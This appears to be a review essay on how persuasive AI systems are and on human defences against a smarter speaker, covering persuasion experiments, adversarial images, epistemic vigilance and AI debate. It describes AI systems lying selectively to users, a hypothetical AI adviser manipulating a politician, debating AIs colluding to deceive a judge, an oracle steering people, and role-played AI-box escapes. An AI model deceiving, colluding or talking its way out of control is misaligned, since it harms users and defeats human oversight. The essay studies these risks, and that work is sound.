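The students caught on and gave fewer points to the assistant's answers as the game went on, but by then it had already lowered their scores. They also failed to learn which of their teammates to trust, perhaps because the teammates were about equally good or because the assistant kept agreeing with the best one at the wrong moments.

The experiment compared each team's later rounds with its earlier ones, when the assistant was fairly accurate. Part of the fall in performance must therefore come from losing good advice, and the comparison doesn't show that the teams did worse than if they had ignored the assistant from the start. The attack also depended on quick and certain feedback, because the assistant needed to know who had been right in every round. If feedback were slower, an adviser would find it harder to plan an attack, but people would also be less likely to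 notice the lies.

Musaffar and colleagues then gave records of the same games to several language models and asked them to divide the points. The attack lowered the models' scores too. The scores of the two that reasoned step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, fell the most, though they had also been the highest before the attack. Those models date from early 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the result is only weak evidence of how a current model would do. Still, it is some reason to be cautious about assuming that people could protect themselves simply by asking a machine whom to trust.

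### Pictures made to mislead machines

Machines are much easier to fool than people in at least one task, recognizing pictures. An image classifier assigns each picture a probability of showing a cat, a dog and so on. An attacker can calculate how each pixel affects these probabilities, then make many tiny changes that together turn a confident "cat" into a confident "dog". Most people would see the same cat with some faint noise. Such pictures often fool other classifiers the attacker has never examined, so researchers wondered whether they might affect human vision too.

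In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool ten image classifiers at once, after adding a stage to the classifiers that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns. People made more mistakes with these pictures than with pictures that had the same changes added upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) appear to report the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and they put the increase in the error rate at between 4 and 9 percentage points.

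To test whether the changes only hid useful detail, Elsayed and colleagues also used pictures for which neither permitted answer was right. For example, they altered a picture of an aeroplane so that classifiers would label it a dog, then gave people "cat" and "dog" as the choices. People picked the intended answer more than half the time, so the changes did push them towards it. But with unlimited time, people generally weren't fooled.

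Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether these small changes affect people who can take as long as they like. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, they showed two versions of one photograph, of an omelette for example, that differed only in those changes, and asked a question such as which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the classifiers scored higher more often than chance would predict, by 3 to 7 percentage points on average. They did so even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. In one of the experiments, people chose that version on 52% of trials with changes of this size, compared with 85.3% for a classifier that had not been used to make the pictures.

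Reports of stronger agreement between people and classifiers don't hold up well. An earlier study used pictures that look meaningless to people but that classifiers label with confidence. About 90% of participants agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). When participants had 48 labels to choose from, they picked the classifier's label for only about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance. In a new experiment with four labels per picture, participants agreed with the classifier on 49.8% of the pictures when the wrong labels were random. When the wrong labels also suited the picture's colours and shapes, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Participants seem to have made sensible guesses from the options they had.

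Human vision thus resisted attacks that defeat machine vision, but nobody had designed these attacks for human vision. The researchers could calculate how every pixel affected a classifier but couldn't do the same for a brain. Elsayed and colleagues observe that people with unlimited time may be more robust, or may be vulnerable to changes that current classifiers can't be used to find. A superintelligent agent with an accurate model of the visual system could look for such changes, though no experiment shows that any large ones exist.

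A 2-point shift could still add up if an agent applied it to millions of people, as Veerabadran and colleagues warn. But they measured the shift by making people choose between two nearly identical pictures, with no other basis for choosing. People deciding between two products or candidates usually have other reasons for their choice, and an agent trying to change their minds could talk to them instead.

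## How persuasive are AI systems today?

In text conversations with strangers, leading AI systems now change people's stated opinions more than expert human persuaders do. The best evidence comes from four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers publicly registered their plans before collecting the data, which kept them from choosing the most favorable analysis afterwards.

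In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with someone who argued for it, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a person or an AI system, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics. Compared with that group, the AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, raised agreement by about 13 points on average, more than any group of human persuaders did.

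| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers tried to give the humans a fair chance. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed over four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations of this kind. The best performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers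 could win up to £1,000, while the top tenth of the random workers received a £10 bonus.

Even the best human debater had an estimated effect of only 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average, after adjusting for the small number of conversations each person held. Among people who initially disagreed with a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

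Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Compared only with the AI systems in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table uses the AI's results from all three experiments.)

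### Slowing the machine down

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before each reply. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. People exchanged as many messages with the slow version as with the fast one, so people quitting early doesn't explain the change.

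The researchers think the AI normally wins because of how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed, but only about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Under the limits, people's ratings of the AI fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Ratings for enjoying the conversation and feeling understood fell about half as much.

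The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. The coaching results imply that coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they matched an AI that made 12. People may be a little more persuasive than machines when both make the same number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated this human advantage at 1.4 points, just short of statistical significance, and it vanished when they excluded the slow AI. The experiment also limited length and speed together, so it can't show which matters more. Long, fast replies may work partly because they leave people little chance to think of objections.

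It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include something that appeals to a particular listener. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of appealing to the listener, the chance that at least one did would be 23% with five claims and 85% with 37. People might also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. That would be a heuristic that uses detail as its cue, like the lender's trust in a detailed business plan.

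Some of the evidence fits this heuristic. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (correlation 0.05), and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. But people who weighed every claim carefully would show the same pattern if they didn't know the facts and didn't look them up.

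Confident wording doesn't seem to explain the AI systems' lead. They used fewer emphatic words than people did, though they also hedged less, and accounting for both differences did not reduce their lead. Fluency is harder to rule out because nobody varied it separately, but the slow AI presumably still wrote fluently, and it did no better than the debaters.

### Training a system to persuade

An earlier and larger project had already suggested that the number of claims affects persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss 707 political positions with 19 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025.

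When the researchers simply told the models to be as persuasive as possible, the average shift was 8.3 points. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, while telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values lowered it below 8.3. Giving a model information about the listener added only about 0.4 points, much less than the common fear that machines will tailor their arguments to each voter would suggest.

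Larger models were modestly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Later training made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same size but different later training were 3.5 points apart.

To see how much deliberate training could increase persuasion, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. The persuading system then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two freely available models. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. People with modest resources could therefore build a strong persuader without a large AI company's help.

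Selecting replies for persuasiveness in this way also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had told the system to mislead anyone. The system chose from only about a dozen candidates per turn. A more capable agent could search far more widely, but nobody has measured whether accuracy would keep falling at the same rate.

Automated fact-checking, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims accurate. But the most persuasive settings tended to be the least accurate. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would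 be inaccurate.

False claims didn't seem to make these systems persuasive. When told to invent information, one model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A system that tries to produce many claims quickly may simply get more of them wrong, but the listener still ends up with false beliefs.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that instructing a model to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive. In the paper's first American experiment, the instruction made little difference to three of the four models tested. With GPT-4.1, it reduced the gain in support for the position from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. This shows that the best method for one system can be a poor one for another. It doesn't refute the link between claims and persuasion, because a model might follow the instruction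 badly.

The same experiment compared the models with campaign advertising. When the models argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state residents pay, support rose by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The models typically wrote about 600 words per conversation, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. Their lead over the video might therefore also come from how much they can say.

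### Voters before an election

People might be easier to persuade about policies they have hardly thought about than about politicians they have known for years. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study in *Nature*, also from December 2025, that tested the harder case. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They instructed the model to stay respectful and factual. They later ran similar experiments before national elections in Canada and Poland.

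According to Science in Poland, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Smithsonian magazine reports that the shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points. The American effects are small compared with those in the policy experiments, perhaps because most voters had settled opinions of both candidates. They are still large for politics, since Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

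Prior knowledge also seems to offer some protection in the policy experiments. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

The models in the *Nature* study moved people towards whichever candidate they were promoting, so the participants weren't only learning who was better. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Perfect Bayesian reasoners with well-calibrated beliefs, like the judge who knows how the prosecutor designs his investigations, would on average not have moved towards the AI's candidate, because they would have expected good arguments for that candidate and discounted them. Real voters often lack relevant facts and may reasonably move when they learn some. Still, the results suggest that many people don't discount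 one-sided arguments enough, even when they know which side the speaker is on.

The models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite being instructed to be factual. A person who trusted both sides' models equally would therefore have taken in more errors from the right-wing side, and could not easily have told from their tone which models were less accurate.

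### Why older studies found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) appears to conflict with these results. It combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour. A typical person who had heard from a model would therefore be more persuaded than about 51% of those who had heard from a human, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

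The age of the models explains part of the conflict. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model in any of them was Claude 3.7.

The format may matter just as much. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single written message and could not reply. An AI gains nothing from its speed in that format, and the length of the message limits how many claims it can make. If the AI's advantage comes mainly from delivering more information, we would expect a tie under these conditions, just as the slowed-down AI tied with the debaters. Consistent with this, Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

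Format doesn't explain all the differences in results, though. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive conversations were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Chen and colleagues found that newer models did better than advertisements, but they report that an earlier conversational study in a similar setting found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Hölbling and colleagues caution against relying heavily on their average across seven studies, because about three-quarters of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. There were too few studies to show which of those differences mattered.

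### Money and lasting effects

People give up nothing by changing a number on a survey, so the fourth of the 2026 experiments tested whether they would donate money. Participants who had earned a £1 bonus could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

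Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The result shows that AI persuasion can affect what people do as well as what they say. It doesn't show that the AI exploited anyone, since a person who comes to care about a charity may be glad to have given. It also doesn't show how people would respond to a request for their savings.

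The effects mostly faded. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that roughly a third remained in the *Nature* study. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from their three opinion experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much of it they gave.

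A single conversation therefore leaves little trace after a year. We don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. Fading also doesn't protect a person who transfers money or reveals a password while persuaded, because she can't undo it when her opinion later reverts.

### From paid surveys to the world

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI systems persuade people in experiments but doubts that they will have as much influence outside them. In Simon (2026), *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, he argues that the hard part is getting people's attention. Researchers pay participants to sit through a conversation about politics, but few people would choose to have one with a campaign's chatbot. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional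 methods. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching the voter, which using a language model does not reduce.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion for the research organisation Forethought. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships and shaping what whole groups believe, and places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional. This is well below what the experiments alone would suggest, because Linch gives more weight to an overall impression that AI persuasion has had little visible effect on the world. That judgement is reasonable, but it is not a measurement. The effect might look small because few people have yet tried to use AI to persuade, or because those who have are hiding it.

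Linch also describes an experiment that may have understated what a model could do. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The contractors' ratings placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, where the model reached about the 98th percentile. Some of these accounts invented identities, such as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so this was manipulation rather than honest persuasion. The two tests measured different things, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. But laboratories rarely let a system lie about who it is, and a hostile agent would not be restricted in this way.

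Getting attention is a bigger obstacle for a political campaign, which has to reach millions of people, than it would be for an agent with a narrow goal. An agent seeking a password might need to persuade only one person, and an employee who works with an AI system every day already reads what it writes. However, an average shift of 13 points on a survey doesn't measure how often a machine could get a particular person to do something forbidden or against their interests. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, an AI agent pressed a real software maintainer, who refused.

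The experiments also leave out several things people rely on for important decisions. Participants talked to a stranger, usually for less than 15 minutes, so they barely test the heuristic of trusting whoever has been right before. A system that had given someone good advice for a year might be much more persuasive than a new one. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that their AI might not have been more persuasive than a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusted.

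These conversations also had nobody arguing the other side. Voters normally hear from both campaigns, and a lender can ask a colleague to look for faults in a plan. A second speaker could answer the first, but a person typing 54 words every 90 seconds would leave most of a fast machine's claims unanswered. If both were equally fast machines, their effects might cancel out, or the listener might face twice as many claims she can't check.

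## Which ways of resisting influence would hold against a smarter speaker?

Outside paid experiments, most attempts to change large numbers of minds fail. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. The average effect in nine new experiments they ran was also zero. They found effects in only two situations. In one, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked unusually hard to find persuadable voters. In the other, the campaign contacted people long before the election and measured the effect immediately, but that effect later faded.

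In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than most scholars have assumed. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people's main mistake today is rejecting information they should have accepted. Nearly everyone who distrusts vaccines, for example, has heard the accurate account and rejected it. The same stubbornness might protect them from a very clever speaker.

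The evidence from elections is weaker than it looks, though. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts Mercier's claim that writers have exaggerated human gullibility, but not his further claim that deception is therefore rare and mostly unsuccessful. A skilled liar can listen to one person's objections and come back the next day, so the failure of a leaflet tells us little about what such a liar can do. The average effect can also be zero even if a few people are easy to persuade. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the campaign group Working America ran early experiments to find such voters. In one state, choosing whom to approach this way gained the group 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing by polls, experience and intuition. An agent that could run many more experiments would presumably find more of these voters.

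### How people check what they hear

Sperber, Mercier and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. Their argument is partly evolutionary. Communication lasts only if speakers and listeners both benefit on average, because listeners who regularly lost out would evolve to stop listening. Chimpanzees mostly ignore a person who points to where something is. Humans take in far more information from one another than chimpanzees do, which would have been disastrous if they couldn't tell good information from bad.

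Some psychologists have argued instead that people believe whatever they hear and only afterwards, if at all, reject it. In one experiment, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements supposedly defining Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. But the participants had no reason to care about these definitions. When later researchers used statements whose falsity mattered, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared.

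Vigilance applies both to the speaker and to what the speaker says. A reliable speaker is competent, meaning she has the right information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and have been right before. People also check whether a claim fits what they already believe. Someone who thinks Gil is a doctor and then hears that he is 22 has to doubt either the speaker or Gil's profession, because medical training takes many years.

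These checks would be much less effective against a superintelligent agent. It would pass a test of competence because it would be competent. Its benevolence would be uncertain, but people often don't judge benevolence separately and instead form one general impression of how trustworthy someone is. They also can't rely on a speaker's manner to reveal a lie. Sperber and colleagues report that people are bad at detecting lies this way, even after training and even when the liar is a three-year-old child.

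The check against existing beliefs has a different weakness. To save effort, people compare a claim only with the few beliefs that come to mind as they interpret it, and a speaker can influence which beliefs those are. In one of the paper's examples, Barbara wants Andy to accept that their friend Steve has a girlfriend, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Among friends, this is a useful way to share a reason. But an agent with a good model of Andy could pick true facts that make a false conclusion seem to follow.

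The evolutionary argument can't fill these gaps, since it concerns the speakers our ancestors dealt with. Mercier agrees that human minds evolved for a different environment, but he expects the mismatch to make people too stubborn rather than too trusting. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that if fakes became impossible to detect and no trusted institutions remained, the result would be "mass indifference and mass stubbornness", and Mercier agreed. But Mercier said he knew little about language models, and the interview came before the experiments in which they out-persuaded professionals. Mercier also writes in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments. A superintelligent agent might be able to earn people's trust and offer them good arguments.

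### Refusing arguments one cannot check

One way to deal with clever arguments is to ignore those one can't check. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends this rule in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He describes being convinced by unorthodox accounts of ancient history, then just as convinced by the rebuttals, and then by each further reply. He concluded that in a subject he didn't know, false arguments convinced him as easily as true ones, so finding an argument convincing was no evidence that it was true. He therefore thought he should keep his original opinion, which in practice meant siding with the established experts.

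The rule's value depends on how often the speakers are honest. Suppose a woman receives proposals that she can't check, and she gains 5 by accepting an honest one and loses 20 by accepting a dishonest one. If she refuses them all, she stays at 0, however clever the dishonest speakers are. Refusing them all is better than accepting them all when fewer than 80% are honest, and a hostile agent could push the share below 80% by sending more dishonest proposals, as it could with the lender's offers.

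This protection works only if she can refuse and still keep what she has. If an engineer warns her that the dam above her town is about to fail, and she ignores the warning because she can't follow the calculations, she could lose everything. She can reduce this risk by taking precautions that would do little harm if the warning were false, such as lowering the water level while other engineers check the figures. She also has to ignore bad arguments rather than do the opposite of what they recommend, because an agent that could predict she would do the opposite could use that to steer her.

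An agent could also get around the rule by making only claims that she can check and leaving out the ones that would change her mind. If she defers to experts instead, it could try to persuade the experts. People also do not always stick to a resolution to refuse. Yudkowsky has reported that he played a confined AI in role-plays and talked some people into letting him out. He never published the transcripts, so nobody can tell whether his methods would work on someone guarding a real system, and a few games with volunteers would be weak evidence anyway.

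### Trust that the speaker has earned

A 2026 forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that people who worry about persuasion should picture a trusted adviser rather than a salesman, whom a sensible person could refuse to hear. Its example is a politician whose AI adviser has long been right. She once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it tells her that her longtime human adviser is secretly undermining her. A think-tank report and her constituents' emails seem to confirm this, but the AI wrote or selected them. When she asks for the case against the accusation, it gives her the weakest arguments it can find.

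The AI in this story doesn't need to be unusually eloquent. Its false claim is only one of many surprising things it has told her, and the others were true. If she refused to listen, she would lose good advice every day and fall behind rivals who took it. Her usual checks wouldn't help much either. Sperber and colleagues point out that agreement among many people is good evidence only if they reached their views independently, and that people seldom notice when this condition fails on a large scale. Here every source leads back to the same AI.

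The story is a scenario rather than evidence, and it assumes an AI that is already trying to deceive. The post also limits its claim to beliefs that are only "slightly crazy", which excludes convincing people that 1 + 1 = 3. But the politician trusts her adviser because of a very common heuristic, and we can calculate where it goes wrong.

Suppose an adviser has given 99 answers and all of them were sound. A rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next event in a series will be a success at

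(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

where *s* is the number of successes so far and *n* is the number of trials. With 99 out of 99, this is 100/101, or about 99%. The rule assumes that every answer has the same unknown chance of being sound, and that before the first answer all values of this chance were equally likely. An adviser who chooses when to lie breaks the first assumption.

Suppose instead that before the first answer, the politician thinks it 50% likely that her adviser is mediocre and right 90% of the time, 45% likely that it is excellent and honest, and 5% likely that it is excellent but will lie when the stakes are high enough. A mediocre adviser would get 99 answers right in a row only about once in 34,000 tries, so the record practically rules that out. Both kinds of excellent adviser would have given 99 sound answers, so the record is no evidence for one over the other. The chance that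 her adviser is waiting to lie has therefore risen from 5% to 10%.

If the next question is the important one, the chance of a sound answer is 90% rather than 99%. This could easily change whether she should follow the advice. If she would gain 1 from good advice and lose 20 from a lie, she can expect to gain 0.79 by following advice that is 99% reliable, but to lose 1.1 if it is 90% reliable. Even after a thousand sound answers to routine questions, the chance that the speaker is a liar would still be 10%.

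A good record is more informative if the adviser can't tell which answers matter. A liar would then have to lie at random, which would show up in its record, or behave well throughout. A listener could disguise some test questions as important decisions, but a superintelligent agent might well recognize them, and some real decisions, such as a transfer of her whole savings, are hard to pass off as routine questions. The students whose AI assistant lied selectively did learn to trust it less, but after every question they found out who had been right, whereas a politician might wait years to learn whether an adviser she dismissed had been loyal.

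### How much better would the speaker have to be?

Writers on AI safety disagree about how persuasive an agent would need to be to gain real power. Some think a slight advantage over people would be enough. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon had only human abilities, yet each took control of a country. An AI could stay out of public view and support many ambitious people, give more help to those who made progress, and wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did until war made it possible for him to take power. Some chatbot users have already become so attached to chatbots, or so deluded, that they have damaged their own lives.

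The opposing view is that societies notice and adapt. People become suspicious when strange things happen around them, whereas an attack that works on one copy of a computer program works on every identical copy until somebody fixes it. Others who want power also have strong reason to resist a newcomer. On this view, easy ways to gain power rarely last, much as easy profits don't last in a competitive market.

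We know from the famous leaders that human-level persuasion can sometimes be enough, but not how often, because historians write much less about the thousands of would-be leaders who had similar ambitions and failed. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance, an agent that backed a thousand people would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But the attempts would not be independent. If they used similar methods, exposing the first few would put everyone on guard against the rest. Leaders like Lenin also commanded parties and armed men, so their careers don't show what talk alone can do.

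Adaptation also takes time. Societies have had centuries to get used to demagogues, and they still sometimes notice them too late. Current AI systems already have a modest advantage over professional persuaders in short text conversations, but a lasting campaign to gain power is a very different task, and those experiments didn't measure how large an advantage it would require. That probably also depends on the target. A whole population may be hard to persuade, while an agent that needed only the head of one AI company would have to persuade one person, who might already be inclined to trust the company's own product.

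### A second AI as a check

People who can't tell whether a smarter speaker is right might still be able to judge a debate between two such speakers. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems take turns arguing for different answers while a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

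Suppose one system tells a lender that a business will earn 8% a year. The lender can't check the whole forecast, but a second system can point to its weakest part, such as the sales expected in the third year. The first system defends that figure by citing a contract, and the second replies that the contract doesn't exist. The lender now only has to check whether it does, which takes one telephone call. The theory behind this process is based on an analogy with solving mathematical problems. In that setting, a judge with limited time who hears from one expert can reliably settle questions whose answers have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can in principle settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take an enormous time.

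Experiments with human judges have given mixed but mostly encouraging results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that reading a single round of opposing arguments did not help people answer hard questions about a text they had little time to read. Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from one expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and tended to become more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested disputed factual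 claims, including claims about Covid-19, and found that people judged better after hearing two opposed AI systems than after hearing one.

This is the best evidence that a defence might survive as speakers get smarter, because greater skill on both sides helped the judges. It also fits the view of Sperber and colleagues that people look mainly for reasons that support their own side. They say this misleads people who think alone but divides the work efficiently when opponents argue and all want the right answer. However, in the story experiments the answer was in a text, and the debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judge knew were genuine. The politician has no such text for checking whether her adviser is loyal. Khan and colleagues also used models far weaker than those of 2026, let alone a superintelligent agent.

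A dishonest debater might also make an argument too complicated for its opponent to refute, a problem Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. Suppose an argument has a hundred steps and one of them is wrong, but the honest debater can't find out which. If it can challenge only one step, it has a 1% chance of picking the faulty one. It can still tell the judge that the argument must contain a mistake, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Having two equally capable debaters may therefore not be enough if it is easier to hide a false step in an argument than to find it.

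*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* raises more practical doubts. The second AI has to be in a position to see the first one's lies, which takes deliberate planning. When the two disagree, a busy official might freeze, side with whichever AI they prefer, or dismiss a lie as an ordinary mistake. The two AIs might also collude. Their interests conflict only over who wins the debate, so if both stood to gain more from deceiving the judge, they could stage a convincing argument and let the false side win.

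## How much could an agent achieve by reasoning and talking alone?

Refusal and debate are defences against an agent that can only talk. A superintelligent agent's other options depend on its channels, the routes by which it can affect the world. Suppose such an agent wants a company's money. If it can only compute on information it already holds, it may work out a perfect plan for taking the money, but it can't carry it out itself. It can settle questions that need no new facts, such as mathematical ones. Its answers change nothing until somebody acts on them, and it has to write each one without seeing how people will react.

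An agent that can hold a conversation could ask a company's finance director to make a payment and change its approach if she hesitates. It could also learn things it couldn't work out by reasoning alone, by asking her how the company approves payments or persuading an engineer to measure something. Some people hope that an "oracle", a machine that only answers questions, would be safe. In a forum discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay on the limits of prediction, one commenter objected that an oracle could choose answers that led people to serve its aims. Another replied that such a machine would really be an agent that acted by answering questions.

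An agent that can also act on networks might not need a company employee's help. It could look for a flaw in the company's payment software, read its email or copy itself to other computers. It could also read most of what people have published and pay strangers to do things for it. It would still depend on people or machines for physical work.

In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity is the superintelligence, with an average IQ of 140, and it passes through all three levels of access. Stars begin to flicker at one bit a second, and after a month and a half the flickers form a picture of about four million bits. Another picture follows every ten years. Physicists gradually work out the laws of the universe that the pictures come from, and millennia later the senders start teaching humans to talk. The senders turn out to be not very intelligent. Humans persuade them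 to grant internet access, then break into their servers, read their physics papers and pay one of them to mix some vials that arrive in the post. The mixture builds microscopic machines that let humans act directly in the senders' world.

All this takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans think about 60 billion times faster. The story illustrates what an agent might achieve with an enormous advantage in thinking time, but it is not evidence that any machine could have one.

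### What a falling apple could show

Yudkowsky argues that a mind could learn a lot from very little data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is a curving of space and time. Yudkowsky adds that the superintelligence might still rank Newton's older theory higher.

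Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit on what anyone can infer from data. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so 20 bits can single out one of about a million equally likely theories. If a theory takes 5,000 bits to write down, a picture of four million bits could hold far more than enough information to identify it. He thinks people hear that a limit exists and assume it is close to what they can do themselves. To reach the limit, a reasoner would have to consider every theory a computer could simulate, favour the simpler ones and update on each bit by Bayes' rule. That would take infinite computing power, and he doubts even a superintelligence would come close.

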